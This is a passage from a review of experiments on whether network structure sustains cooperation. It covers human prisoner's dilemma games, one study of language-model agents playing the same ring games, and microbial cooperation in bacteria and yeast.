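Copying the best-paid neighbour is hard to detect in these data because that neighbour is usually a defector, so anyone who defects seems to be copying. In the 2010 experiment by Grujić and colleagues, more than 70% of choices matched what copying the best-paid neighbour would produce. The researchers then shuffled the participants' positions on the lattice, keeping each person's sequence of choices, and found that about as many choices matched by chance. When asked afterwards how they had decided, no participant mentioned copying the most successful neighbour.

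In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) repeated this test on the data from the 4 × 4 lattices. About 75% of choices matched copy-the-best, slightly but significantly more than chance. Traulsen and colleagues had found that participants were more likely to switch to a neighbour's strategy when it had earned more. But in the large Spanish experiment, the payoff differences participants saw did not predict what they did next. The evidence that people copy success is therefore weak and comes mostly from one data set.

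People's choices depended much more clearly on what they and their neighbours had done in the previous round. Grujić and colleagues called the most common pattern moody conditional cooperation. People who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours had cooperated. People who had just defected were unlikely to cooperate whatever their neighbours had done, and were slightly less likely to do so when many had cooperated.

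Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, describe this behaviour with two straight lines. If a share x of the neighbours cooperated in the last round, the probability of cooperating in the next is

- 0.38 + 0.62x for a person who cooperated in the last round, and
- 0.15 − 0.1x for a person who defected.

When half the neighbours cooperated, the probabilities are 0.69 and 0.10.

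Not everyone behaved this way. In the last part of the experiment with 169 students, the researchers classified 91 participants as moody conditional cooperators. Another 69 always or mostly defected, and only 9 always or mostly cooperated. All three groups earned similar amounts, so nobody had much reason to change their behavior.

The pattern is well established. Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, count at least five independent experiments that show it, including one at a fair in Barcelona with participants aged 17 to 87. They also cite a meta-analysis that found it in data from the 4 × 4 lattices.

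It is less clear whether moody conditional cooperation is a form of direct reciprocity. Grujić and colleagues thought so in 2010, because the pattern changed when neighbours changed every round. In that case, people who had just cooperated were less likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours had cooperated. There is no point in rewarding people one will probably not meet again. But in the data from the 4 × 4 lattices, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues found the same pattern whether neighbours were fixed or changing. Perhaps those students carried their mood from one set of partners to the next.

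### Why this behaviour makes the network irrelevant

Suppose that everyone is a moody conditional cooperator and that a typical neighbourhood has the same share of cooperators as the whole population, x. The share in the next round is then

x(0.38 + 0.62x) + (1 − x)(0.15 − 0.1x).

Cooperation starts at 60%, falls to 49%, 38%, 31% and 26% in the next four rounds, and settles at 21%. It declines because cooperators easily switch to defecting when a few neighbours defect, while defectors seldom switch back. It does not disappear because about one defector in eight tries cooperating again in each round.

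This calculation leaves out payoffs, so a cluster of cooperators cannot spread by earning more than the players around it. It also leaves out the number of neighbours, so a person with two cooperators among four neighbours responds like one with eight among sixteen.

Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues simulated 10,000 players, some of whom mostly cooperated or mostly defected whatever their neighbours did. The long-run level of cooperation was the same on a square lattice, a random network and a Barabási–Albert network as in a well-mixed population. The network affected how payoffs were distributed and, slightly, how quickly cooperation reached that level.

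This explains why the lattice and the uneven network gave the same result. But the researchers took the two lines from an experiment with one set of payoffs, and they had no way to tell how the lines would change with other payoffs. If a larger benefit made people more forgiving, cooperation could settle at a higher level, which the model could not predict.

### Where the behaviour may come from

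Cimini and Sánchez used simulations to ask which way of adapting could produce moody conditional cooperators. Each player had its own version of the two lines and adjusted it over time. They tried several copying rules, including proportional copying, the Fermi formula, death-birth replacement and copy-the-best. Under these rules, the level of cooperation usually depended on the network, and the surviving behaviour differed from run to run. Under best response, everyone ended up defecting.

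Only reinforcement learning matched the experiments. Under this rule, players tend to repeat an action that earned at least as much as they aspired to and avoid one that earned less. They ignore what others do and earn. Cooperation settled at about 30% on every network, and the players' lines came to resemble those measured in experiments.

An example shows how such a rule can produce moodiness. Take the payoffs of 7 and 10 from the Spanish experiments, four neighbours, and an aspiration of 3.5 per neighbour:

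| Cooperating neighbours | Cooperator earns per neighbour | Defector earns per neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 5.25 (satisfied, cooperates again) | 7.5 (satisfied, defects again) |
| 1 of 4 | 1.75 (dissatisfied, may defect) | 2.5 (dissatisfied, may cooperate) |

Cooperators therefore become more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours do, and defectors become less likely to do so. An observer would conclude that these players react to their neighbours, but they react only to their own earnings.

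The result depends on the payoff players aspire to. Cooperation settled at about 50% when the aspiration was above the payoff for mutual cooperation. When it was below the payoff for mutual defection, the network mattered again, and well-mixed populations ended in full defection. Cimini and Sánchez consider such low aspirations implausible, and aspirations stayed in the middle range when players could adjust their own.

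Horita and colleagues ran experiments in which people played in groups of four. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (Realpe-Gómez, Andrighetto and colleagues, 2016) reports that a learning model with no information about other people's choices fitted their data about as well as moody conditional cooperation did. But participants in these games can work out from their own payoffs how many neighbours cooperated, so it is hard to tell the two explanations apart.

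Realpe-Gómez and colleagues prefer a combined explanation, in which people learn from what they earned or could have earned but also care about complying with a norm of cooperation. Their model reproduces the decline in cooperation on the 25 × 25 lattice and the variation in cooperation rates among participants. It cannot explain why the network had no effect, because it assumes there was none.

### An experiment in which cooperation lasted

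In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) suspected that earlier experiments had used payoffs too unfavourable for network reciprocity. They used the b/c > k rule as a guide, although its derivation assumes weak selection and death-birth replacement, neither of which describes people.

Participants played a donation game on a ring, each linked to the nearest one, two or three people on either side, so the number of neighbours, k, was 2, 4 or 6. Cooperating cost 10 units per neighbour and gave each neighbour b units. Everyone saw their neighbours' choices and total payoffs.

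In the first experiment, 109 Yale students played 50 rounds in groups of about eight, with k = 2 and b/c = 6. With fixed neighbours, cooperation stayed high and showed no significant trend. When the researchers shuffled positions every round, cooperation declined, and in the second half it was significantly lower than with fixed neighbours.

The second experiment tested the rule with 1,163 people recruited online, who played in groups of about 24 for 15 rounds. The researchers set k and b/c each to 2, 4 or 6 and ran all nine combinations four times. They did not tell participants how many rounds there would be.

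Three of the nine combinations satisfy the rule b/c > k: b/c = 4 or 6 with two neighbours, and b/c = 6 with four. In these, cooperation dipped at first and then held steady through the second half of the game. In the other six, it kept falling. Cooperation in the last round was no higher when b/c equalled k than when b/c was below k.

Clusters of cooperators also formed when b/c exceeded k. Rand, Nowak and colleagues measured clustering by subtracting the share of cooperators among defectors' neighbours from the share among cooperators' neighbours. The difference rose quickly above zero in the three combinations with b/c above k and stayed close to zero in the others. Defectors earned significantly more than cooperators when b/c was at most k, but not when it was higher.

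Two checks support the role of the network. The researchers repeated the three favourable combinations with shuffled neighbours, and cooperation declined. They also controlled for the possibility that people cooperate more when b/c is high, whatever the number of neighbours. They still found a difference between combinations that satisfied the rule and those that did not, although the evidence for more cooperation in the last round became borderline (P = 0.047).

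### Why the experiments disagree

Rand, Nowak and colleagues compared the payoffs and numbers of neighbours in the earlier experiments. Games that are not donation games have no b/c, so they used an equivalent ratio,

Q* = (P + S − R − T) / (R + S − P − T),

which equals b/c in a donation game.

| Experiment | People per network | Neighbours | b/c or Q* | Rounds | Cooperation with fixed neighbours |
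|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 16 | 4 | 3 | 25 | Fell from 70% |
| Grujić and colleagues (2010) | 169 | 8 | 5.67 | 47 and 58 | Fell to about 20% |
| Suri and Watts | 24 | 5 | 2.67 | 10 | Same on all networks |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 625 | 4 | 5.67 | 51 | Fell from 60% to about 30% |
| Same, uneven network | 604 | 3.13 on average | 5.67 | 51 | Fell from 60% to about 30% |
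| Rand, Nowak and colleagues, b/c above k | About 8 or 24 | 2 or 4 | 4 or 6 | 50 or 15 | Held steady |

The first three experiments do not meet the rule's condition, so their results are consistent with it. The two networks of Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues do meet it, but cooperation still fell. Rand, Nowak and colleagues object that the Spanish team ran each network only once. This would be a reasonable objection to a small difference between conditions, but more than 600 people on each network behaved in the same way.

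With the payoffs of 7 and 10 used in these experiments, Ohtsuki and Nowak's equation for death-birth replacement predicts a mixture in which 33% of players cooperate if everyone has eight neighbours and 83% if everyone has four. The observed levels were about 20% and 30%. Cooperation was somewhat higher with four neighbours, but the difference was much smaller than predicted. The two experiments also differed in size and participants, so even that small difference may have another cause.

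A second difference is that mutual cooperation was less secure in the Spanish games than the ratio of 5.67 suggests. In those games, a player gained 3 cents by defecting against each cooperating neighbour and lost nothing by defecting against a defector. On the ring with b/c = 6, a cooperator made a net gain of five times its cost from each cooperating neighbour. People may respond to how much mutual cooperation is worth rather than to the combination of payoffs that matters in the theory.

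The experiment on rings shows that fixed neighbours can sustain human cooperation, but it does not show that people cooperated by copying successful neighbours. Rand, Nowak and colleagues argue that repeated play with the same partners cannot be the whole explanation, because participants also had fixed partners in the experiments where networks failed to sustain cooperation. However, reciprocity can also produce a threshold for cooperation that rises with the number of neighbours, k.

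Suppose that all k neighbours of a person are cooperating and respond like the moody conditional cooperators above. If the person cooperates rather than defects, each neighbour sees a share of cooperators that is 1/k higher and is therefore 0.62/k more likely to cooperate in the next round. The expected return from all the neighbours together is 0.62b, whatever the value of k. Cooperating costs ck, so the return in the next round exceeds the cost if b/c is above about 1.6k. Counting later rounds would lower this threshold, but the cost would still grow with the number of neighbours while the return would not.

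Reciprocity depends on the number of neighbours because people must make one choice for all of them. A person who responds to one neighbour's defection by defecting also stops helping the others, who may then defect in turn. This response affects at most one bystander when a person has two neighbours, but up to seven when they have eight. Shuffling removes both reciprocity and network reciprocity, so the control condition cannot separate them. An experiment in which people chose separately for each neighbour would help, because reciprocity would no longer depend on the number of neighbours in this way.

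More recent work has not settled whether fixed networks sustain cooperation. *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (2023) reports another decline. Cooperation averaged 69.5% at the start across the experiment's four conditions, and by round 15 it was 42.8% in the groups whose links could not change. Cooperation has lasted more reliably in experiments where people can cut their links to defectors.

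The position of cooperative people in the network may also matter. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, a review, lists it among the possible reasons why experiments do not find the predicted effect, along with low benefits, conditional cooperation and people learning from others that free-riding is profitable. *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness* (2025) reports evidence from the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Offers became fairer when responders previously identified as having a strong preference for fairness occupied the well-connected positions of an uneven network. The result may not carry over to the prisoner's dilemma, where players cannot punish a partner directly as responders do by rejecting an unfair offer.

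### The same design with language models

Han, Battu and colleagues (2024), in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*, repeated the ring experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which they told to pretend to be human participants. They used groups of 8 and 25 agents and ran each condition five times. GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time whatever b/c and k were, often alternating between more and less cooperation from round to round. GPT-4 cooperated more when b/c was high and k was low, but with k = 2 and b/c = 6 it cooperated more with shuffled neighbours than with fixed ones, the opposite of what people did. In a separate test, an agent started with four cooperating neighbours, and the researchers gradually replaced three of them with defectors. Claude and GPT-4 went from high cooperation to almost none, while Mixtral and GPT-3.5 began near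 50% and responded less. These models are now several generations old, and the study used only one set of instructions, so it cannot show how much the results depend on the wording.

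## Experiments with microbes

Microbes fit the models better than people do. A cell inherits its strategy from its mother cell and passes it on by growing and dividing, so its growth rate is its payoff. If cells stay where they are born, offspring end up next to relatives, as they do under death-birth replacement. A researcher can create a defector by altering a single gene. In most experiments with people, conditional behaviour made the network irrelevant, but such behaviour cannot arise in a cell whose genes fix its strategy.

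Microbes also differ from the players in the models because they usually cooperate by releasing something useful into their surroundings or by leaving food uneaten, so the benefit goes to whichever cells are close enough to use it.

### Bacteria in flasks and on chips

When food runs low, normal *Escherichia coli* bacteria stop multiplying, which leaves enough food to keep the population alive longer. Mutants with a weakened version of the rpoS gene keep growing. In *Spatial Structure Facilitates Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, Hol, Galajda and colleagues (2013) treated the normal bacteria as cooperators and the mutants as defectors, which microbiologists often call cheaters. To test these labels, they first grew each type alone. The mutant culture was denser after one day, but many of the mutants had died by day four, while the normal culture had kept its numbers.

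They then mixed the two types in 15 shaken cultures that started with 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% defectors. The types glowed in different colours, so a machine could count each type over the following week.

Hol and colleagues used growth measurements to infer which game the bacteria were playing. In the replicator equation, the growth of the defectors' share, y, depends on how much more they earn than cooperators, which is (1 − y)(T − R) + y(P − S). When defectors are very rare, this difference is close to T − R, so the growth rate of their share measures the gain from exploiting cooperators. When defectors are very common, the difference is close to P − S. The signs of T − R and P − S determine which game it is.

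| T − R | P − S | Game | Outcome in a well-mixed population | When it appeared in the flasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Positive | Stag hunt | The type that starts common enough takes over | First day |
| Positive | Positive | Prisoner's dilemma | Defectors take over | After the first day, and again from day 5 |
| Positive | Negative | Snowdrift | Both types coexist | Nearly, on days 3 and 4 |

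The game changed because the bacteria used up their food and altered the liquid around them. The defectors' share eventually rose in all 15 cultures, and Hol and colleagues infer that cooperators would have died out in the long run.

The other half of the experiment took place in tiny habitats etched into silicon. Each had 85 chambers, 0.1 mm square, in a row linked by narrow corridors. The researchers put equal numbers of cooperators and defectors into 20 such habitats and photographed them for up to five and a half days. The bacteria could swim, stick to surfaces and form clumps. The defectors' share varied greatly between chambers and over time, but across a whole habitat it stayed around one half. It also stayed around one half in habitats with a single long chamber of equal volume, where the bacteria formed clumps up to tens of micrometres across. Some clumps were almost pure and others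 were mixed. The bacteria therefore created enough structure to sustain cooperation without walls to separate them.

Hol and colleagues call this coexistence, but their estimates suggest something weaker. In the habitats, T − R and P − S both fluctuated around zero, so neither type had an advantage. Nothing pushed the population back towards an even mixture, so chance would eventually eliminate one type. The estimates of zero are also not very reliable. At every time point, the researchers re-sorted the chambers into eight groups by their share of defectors and followed the average of each group. A group's average could therefore never leave its range, which makes an advantage harder to see. The steady overall share of defectors is better evidence that they had lost the advantage they had in the flasks.

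The habitats and shaken cultures differed in volume as well as mixing. Each habitat held about 13 billionths of a litre and each shaken culture held 10 millilitres, so differences in food or waste may also have affected the results.

### Yeast colonies that grow outwards

Baker's yeast prefers simple sugars such as glucose, but it can live on sucrose by making invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose into simple sugars just outside the cell membrane. According to *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, the producing cell captures only about 1% of these sugars, and the rest drifts away to feed others. Making invertase uses resources, so cells without the gene can exploit those that have it. However, when Gore and colleagues mixed the two types in liquid, the types usually coexisted, as in a snowdrift game.

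Van Dyken, Müller and colleagues (2013), in *Spatial population expansion promotes the evolution of cooperation*, made two changes to create a prisoner's dilemma. They used a richer growth medium, in which defectors could grow slowly even without cooperators. They also added a growth-slowing drug to the medium and made the defectors resistant to it. The drug slowed only the cooperators, so a higher dose increased the disadvantage of cooperating. In shaken liquid, cooperators then declined from every starting share, although a pure population of cooperators grew faster than one of defectors.

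The researchers also placed droplets of mixed cells containing 1%, 10%, 50%, 90% or 99% cooperators on solid medium and let colonies grow for about a week. Yeast cells cannot move by themselves, so a colony spreads as dividing cells push one another outwards. The cooperators' share at first fell about as fast as in liquid. It then rose as the colony expanded, even when cooperators were rare at the start, and over a range of drug doses. Defectors remained common in the middle of the colony, where growth had started.

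This recovery began by chance. Only a few cells at the edge of a colony leave descendants in new territory, so one type can disappear from a stretch of the edge by luck. That stretch then produces only the remaining type, and the colony divides into wedge-shaped sectors of pure cooperators and pure defectors. Selection then favours the cooperators, because their sectors grow outwards faster and widen at the expense of neighbouring defector sectors.

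An expanding front of cells advances at a speed proportional to the square root of the cells' growth rate. In one set of simulations, Van Dyken and colleagues used a benefit of b = 0.5 and a cost of c = 0.1, relative to a baseline growth rate of 1. A front of cooperators then grows at rate 1.4 and advances √1.4, or about 1.18, times as fast as a front of defectors. Defectors can still invade the cooperators from behind, but their growth advantage is only 0.1, so they spread at about a quarter of the speed of the cooperating front and never catch up.

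Two checks support this explanation. On glucose, where neither type needs the enzyme, cooperators that started at 90% declined whenever the drug imposed a cost. In simulations of a population expanding along a single line, where there are no neighbouring sectors to overtake, cooperators took over the front no more often than expected by chance, and less often as the cost rose. So cooperators gain from being separated by chance only if the separated groups then compete.

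Here cooperators spread into empty space faster than defectors, whereas in the lattice models every site is usually full and clusters of cooperators resist invasion by defectors. Van Dyken and colleagues note that the cooperators' advantage lasts only while the colony expands, and suggest that repeated cycles of expansion and contraction may be necessary to maintain it.

Datta, Korolev and colleagues (2013), in *Range expansion promotes cooperation in an experimental microbial metapopulation*, found a similar advantage in yeast spreading through a set of linked populations. Cooperators became more common at the front and could outrun an invading wave of defectors. Korolev, Datta and Gore's *Eco-evolutionary feedback during range expansions* (2014) distinguishes expansions in which both types advance together as one mixed wave from those in which the wave splits, with cooperators in front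 and defectors following.

Expansion does not always help cooperation, however. In *The collapse of cooperation during range expansion of Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2024) studied bacteria that swarm across surfaces. According to Duke University's *Bacterial colonies fail to reach their potential*, the cells release a slippery substance that helps the colony move. Over repeated cycles of expansion on solid medium, defectors became more common until the colonies could no longer spread well, but defectors did not invade in mixed liquid cultures. Luo and colleagues explain that expansion prolonged swarming, which gave defectors more time to exploit cooperation.

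The contrast with yeast may also be due to movement. Van Dyken and colleagues warned that their sectors would blur or fail to form if cells moved far enough, and swarming bacteria move much more than yeast.

### When the product spreads too far

In the two-player lattice models, a cooperator helps only its direct neighbours, but a substance that diffuses through a colony may feed cells much further away, including defectors. *Non-Local Interaction via Diffusible Resource Prevents Coexistence of Cooperators and Cheaters* (Borenstein, Meir and colleagues, 2013) models this case on a square lattice. Producers release a substance that speeds up the growth of every cell it reaches, but producing it slows their own growth. Each dividing cell replaces one of its four neighbours.

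In the model, producers and non-producers never coexisted for long. If the substance barely left the cell that made it, producers won when the benefit exceeded the cost and lost otherwise. If it spread widely, cells on both sides of a border between the two types received almost the same amount, but only producers bore the cost. Producers deep inside a cluster no longer protected those at its edge, because their product also reached the non-producers across the border. At one fairly long range, producers broke even only when the benefit was about 50 times the cost, and then one type took over by chance. As a check, the researchers gave each type a substance that helped only the other, and the two types then coexisted.

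Borenstein and colleagues go too far in concluding that lattice games may have little relevance to microbes. Public goods games on lattices also let players benefit others who are not their neighbours, and cooperators and defectors coexist in those games over a range of r. The replacement rule probably matters as well, because their cells follow birth-death replacement, which never favours cooperation in the donation game.

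Allen, Gore and Nowak (2013), in *Spatial dilemmas of diffusible public goods*, used death-birth replacement instead and derived an exact condition under weak selection. Each unit of product hops at random between neighbouring cells until one of them uses it, and λ is the average number of hops. If the producer uses a fraction φ₀ of its own product and each neighbour uses a fraction φ₁ on average, selection favours producers when

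b/c > 1/(φ₀ + φ₁),

where b is the total benefit from one producer's output. The rule includes the earlier one as a special case. If the whole benefit went to the k neighbours in equal shares, φ₀ would be 0 and φ₁ would be 1/k, which gives b/c > k.

On a large square lattice with λ = 3, the producer uses 30% of its product and each neighbour 7%, so b/c must be above 1/0.376, or 2.66. The threshold rises with the number of hops, but it stays below that of a well-mixed population:

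| Average number of hops, λ | Cells in a line | Square lattice | Well-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.37 | 1.64 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.82 | 2.66 | 4 |
| 9 | 2.68 | 5.12 | 10 |

Allen, Gore and Nowak calculated that simple sugars travel about 10 micrometres, or three cell lengths, in a tightly packed yeast colony before a cell takes them up. They therefore set λ to 3, which is probably too low. A particle that hops at random needs about nine hops to end up three cells away, and at λ = 9 the threshold on a square lattice is nearly twice as high.

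Two earlier experiments may have disagreed because the microbes' products spread over different distances. Kümmerli and colleagues found that a thicker medium favoured *Pseudomonas* bacteria that release an iron-collecting molecule, while Le Gac and Doebeli found that it made no difference to *E. coli* that release a toxin against competitors. A thicker medium keeps relatives together in both cases, but Allen, Gore and Nowak point out that it slowed the spread of the iron-collecting molecule much more than that of the toxin. Some microbes create such conditions themselves by living in biofilms, layers of cells held together by a sticky matrix. *Cooperative environmental engineering via biofilm formation can stabilize consumer-resource systems* notes that the matrix keeps shared products closer to the cells that made them.

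Le Bec, Pouzet and colleagues (2024), in *Optogenetic spatial patterning of cooperation in yeast populations*, tested how the size of a patch of cooperators affects their advantage over non-cooperators. They engineered yeast that makes large amounts of invertase only under blue light, spread it evenly in a gel containing sucrose, and projected stripes of light onto it. The stripes varied in width but always covered a quarter of the area. After 40 hours, the cells in the light had the greatest advantage over those in the dark when the stripes were between about 1.25 and 5 mm wide.

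In narrower stripes, so much sugar leaked out that the defectors grew almost as well as the cooperators. In wider ones, the cooperators in the middle ran short of sucrose because those at the edges used up the supply arriving from the dark areas. Defectors cannot digest sucrose, so the sucrose in their territory was left for the cooperators next to it. The lattice models leave out this competition for raw material, and in most of them a cooperator surrounded by cooperators does best.

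These distances are in millimetres, hundreds of times longer than the three cell lengths estimated for a packed colony. One likely reason is that the cells in the gel were much sparser at first, so sugar travelled further before a cell took it up. The experiment measured growth rather than evolution, because the light determined each cell's strategy and the gel kept cells from pushing into one another's space.

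### Thresholds, hubs and evolving strategies

The experiments show that cells can form clusters of their own kind without recognising one another, and that this can remove or reverse a defector's advantage. They do not test the numerical thresholds. Testing the b/c > k rule would require varying the number of neighbours and the benefit-to-cost ratio separately, as Rand, Nowak and colleagues did with people on rings. Van Dyken and colleagues varied only the cost, and a cooperating sector in a colony outgrows a defecting one whenever b > c, however many neighbours each cell has.

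These experiments also do not test whether hubs help cooperation. Chakraborty, Nemzer and Kassen (2023), in *Experimental evidence that network topology can accelerate the spread of beneficial mutations*, compared networks, including stars in which several populations of bacteria exchange cells through a central one, and found that the network's shape can help a beneficial mutation spread. *Accelerated evolution in networked metapopulations of Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (2026) reports that hubs can also speed up adaptation. These findings may not apply to cooperation, because a beneficial mutation helps the cell that carries it, whereas a cooperator has to survive exploitation.

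The networks in these experiments also differ from those in the theory in that each node is a whole population, not a single cell, and researchers usually move cells between nodes when they transfer them to fresh medium. Abbara, Pagani and colleagues (2024) warn in *Mutant fate in spatially structured populations on graphs* that such differences make it hard to compare experiments with the theory, and they offer a model closer to laboratory practice. A star network of well-mixed populations might therefore behave quite differently from a star network of individual players.

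Microbes can also evolve new strategies, which complicates long experiments. Hol and colleagues stopped after about a week partly because normal *E. coli* tend to produce defecting mutants after about ten days. In *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation* (Raj and Saini, 2024), yeast cooperators became more common when grown with defectors for about 200 generations. These cooperators had duplicated parts of their genome, which probably let them keep more of the sugar they released. A cooperator that keeps more of its own product needs less help from its neighbours, so a rise in cooperation over many generations need not come from spatial structure.
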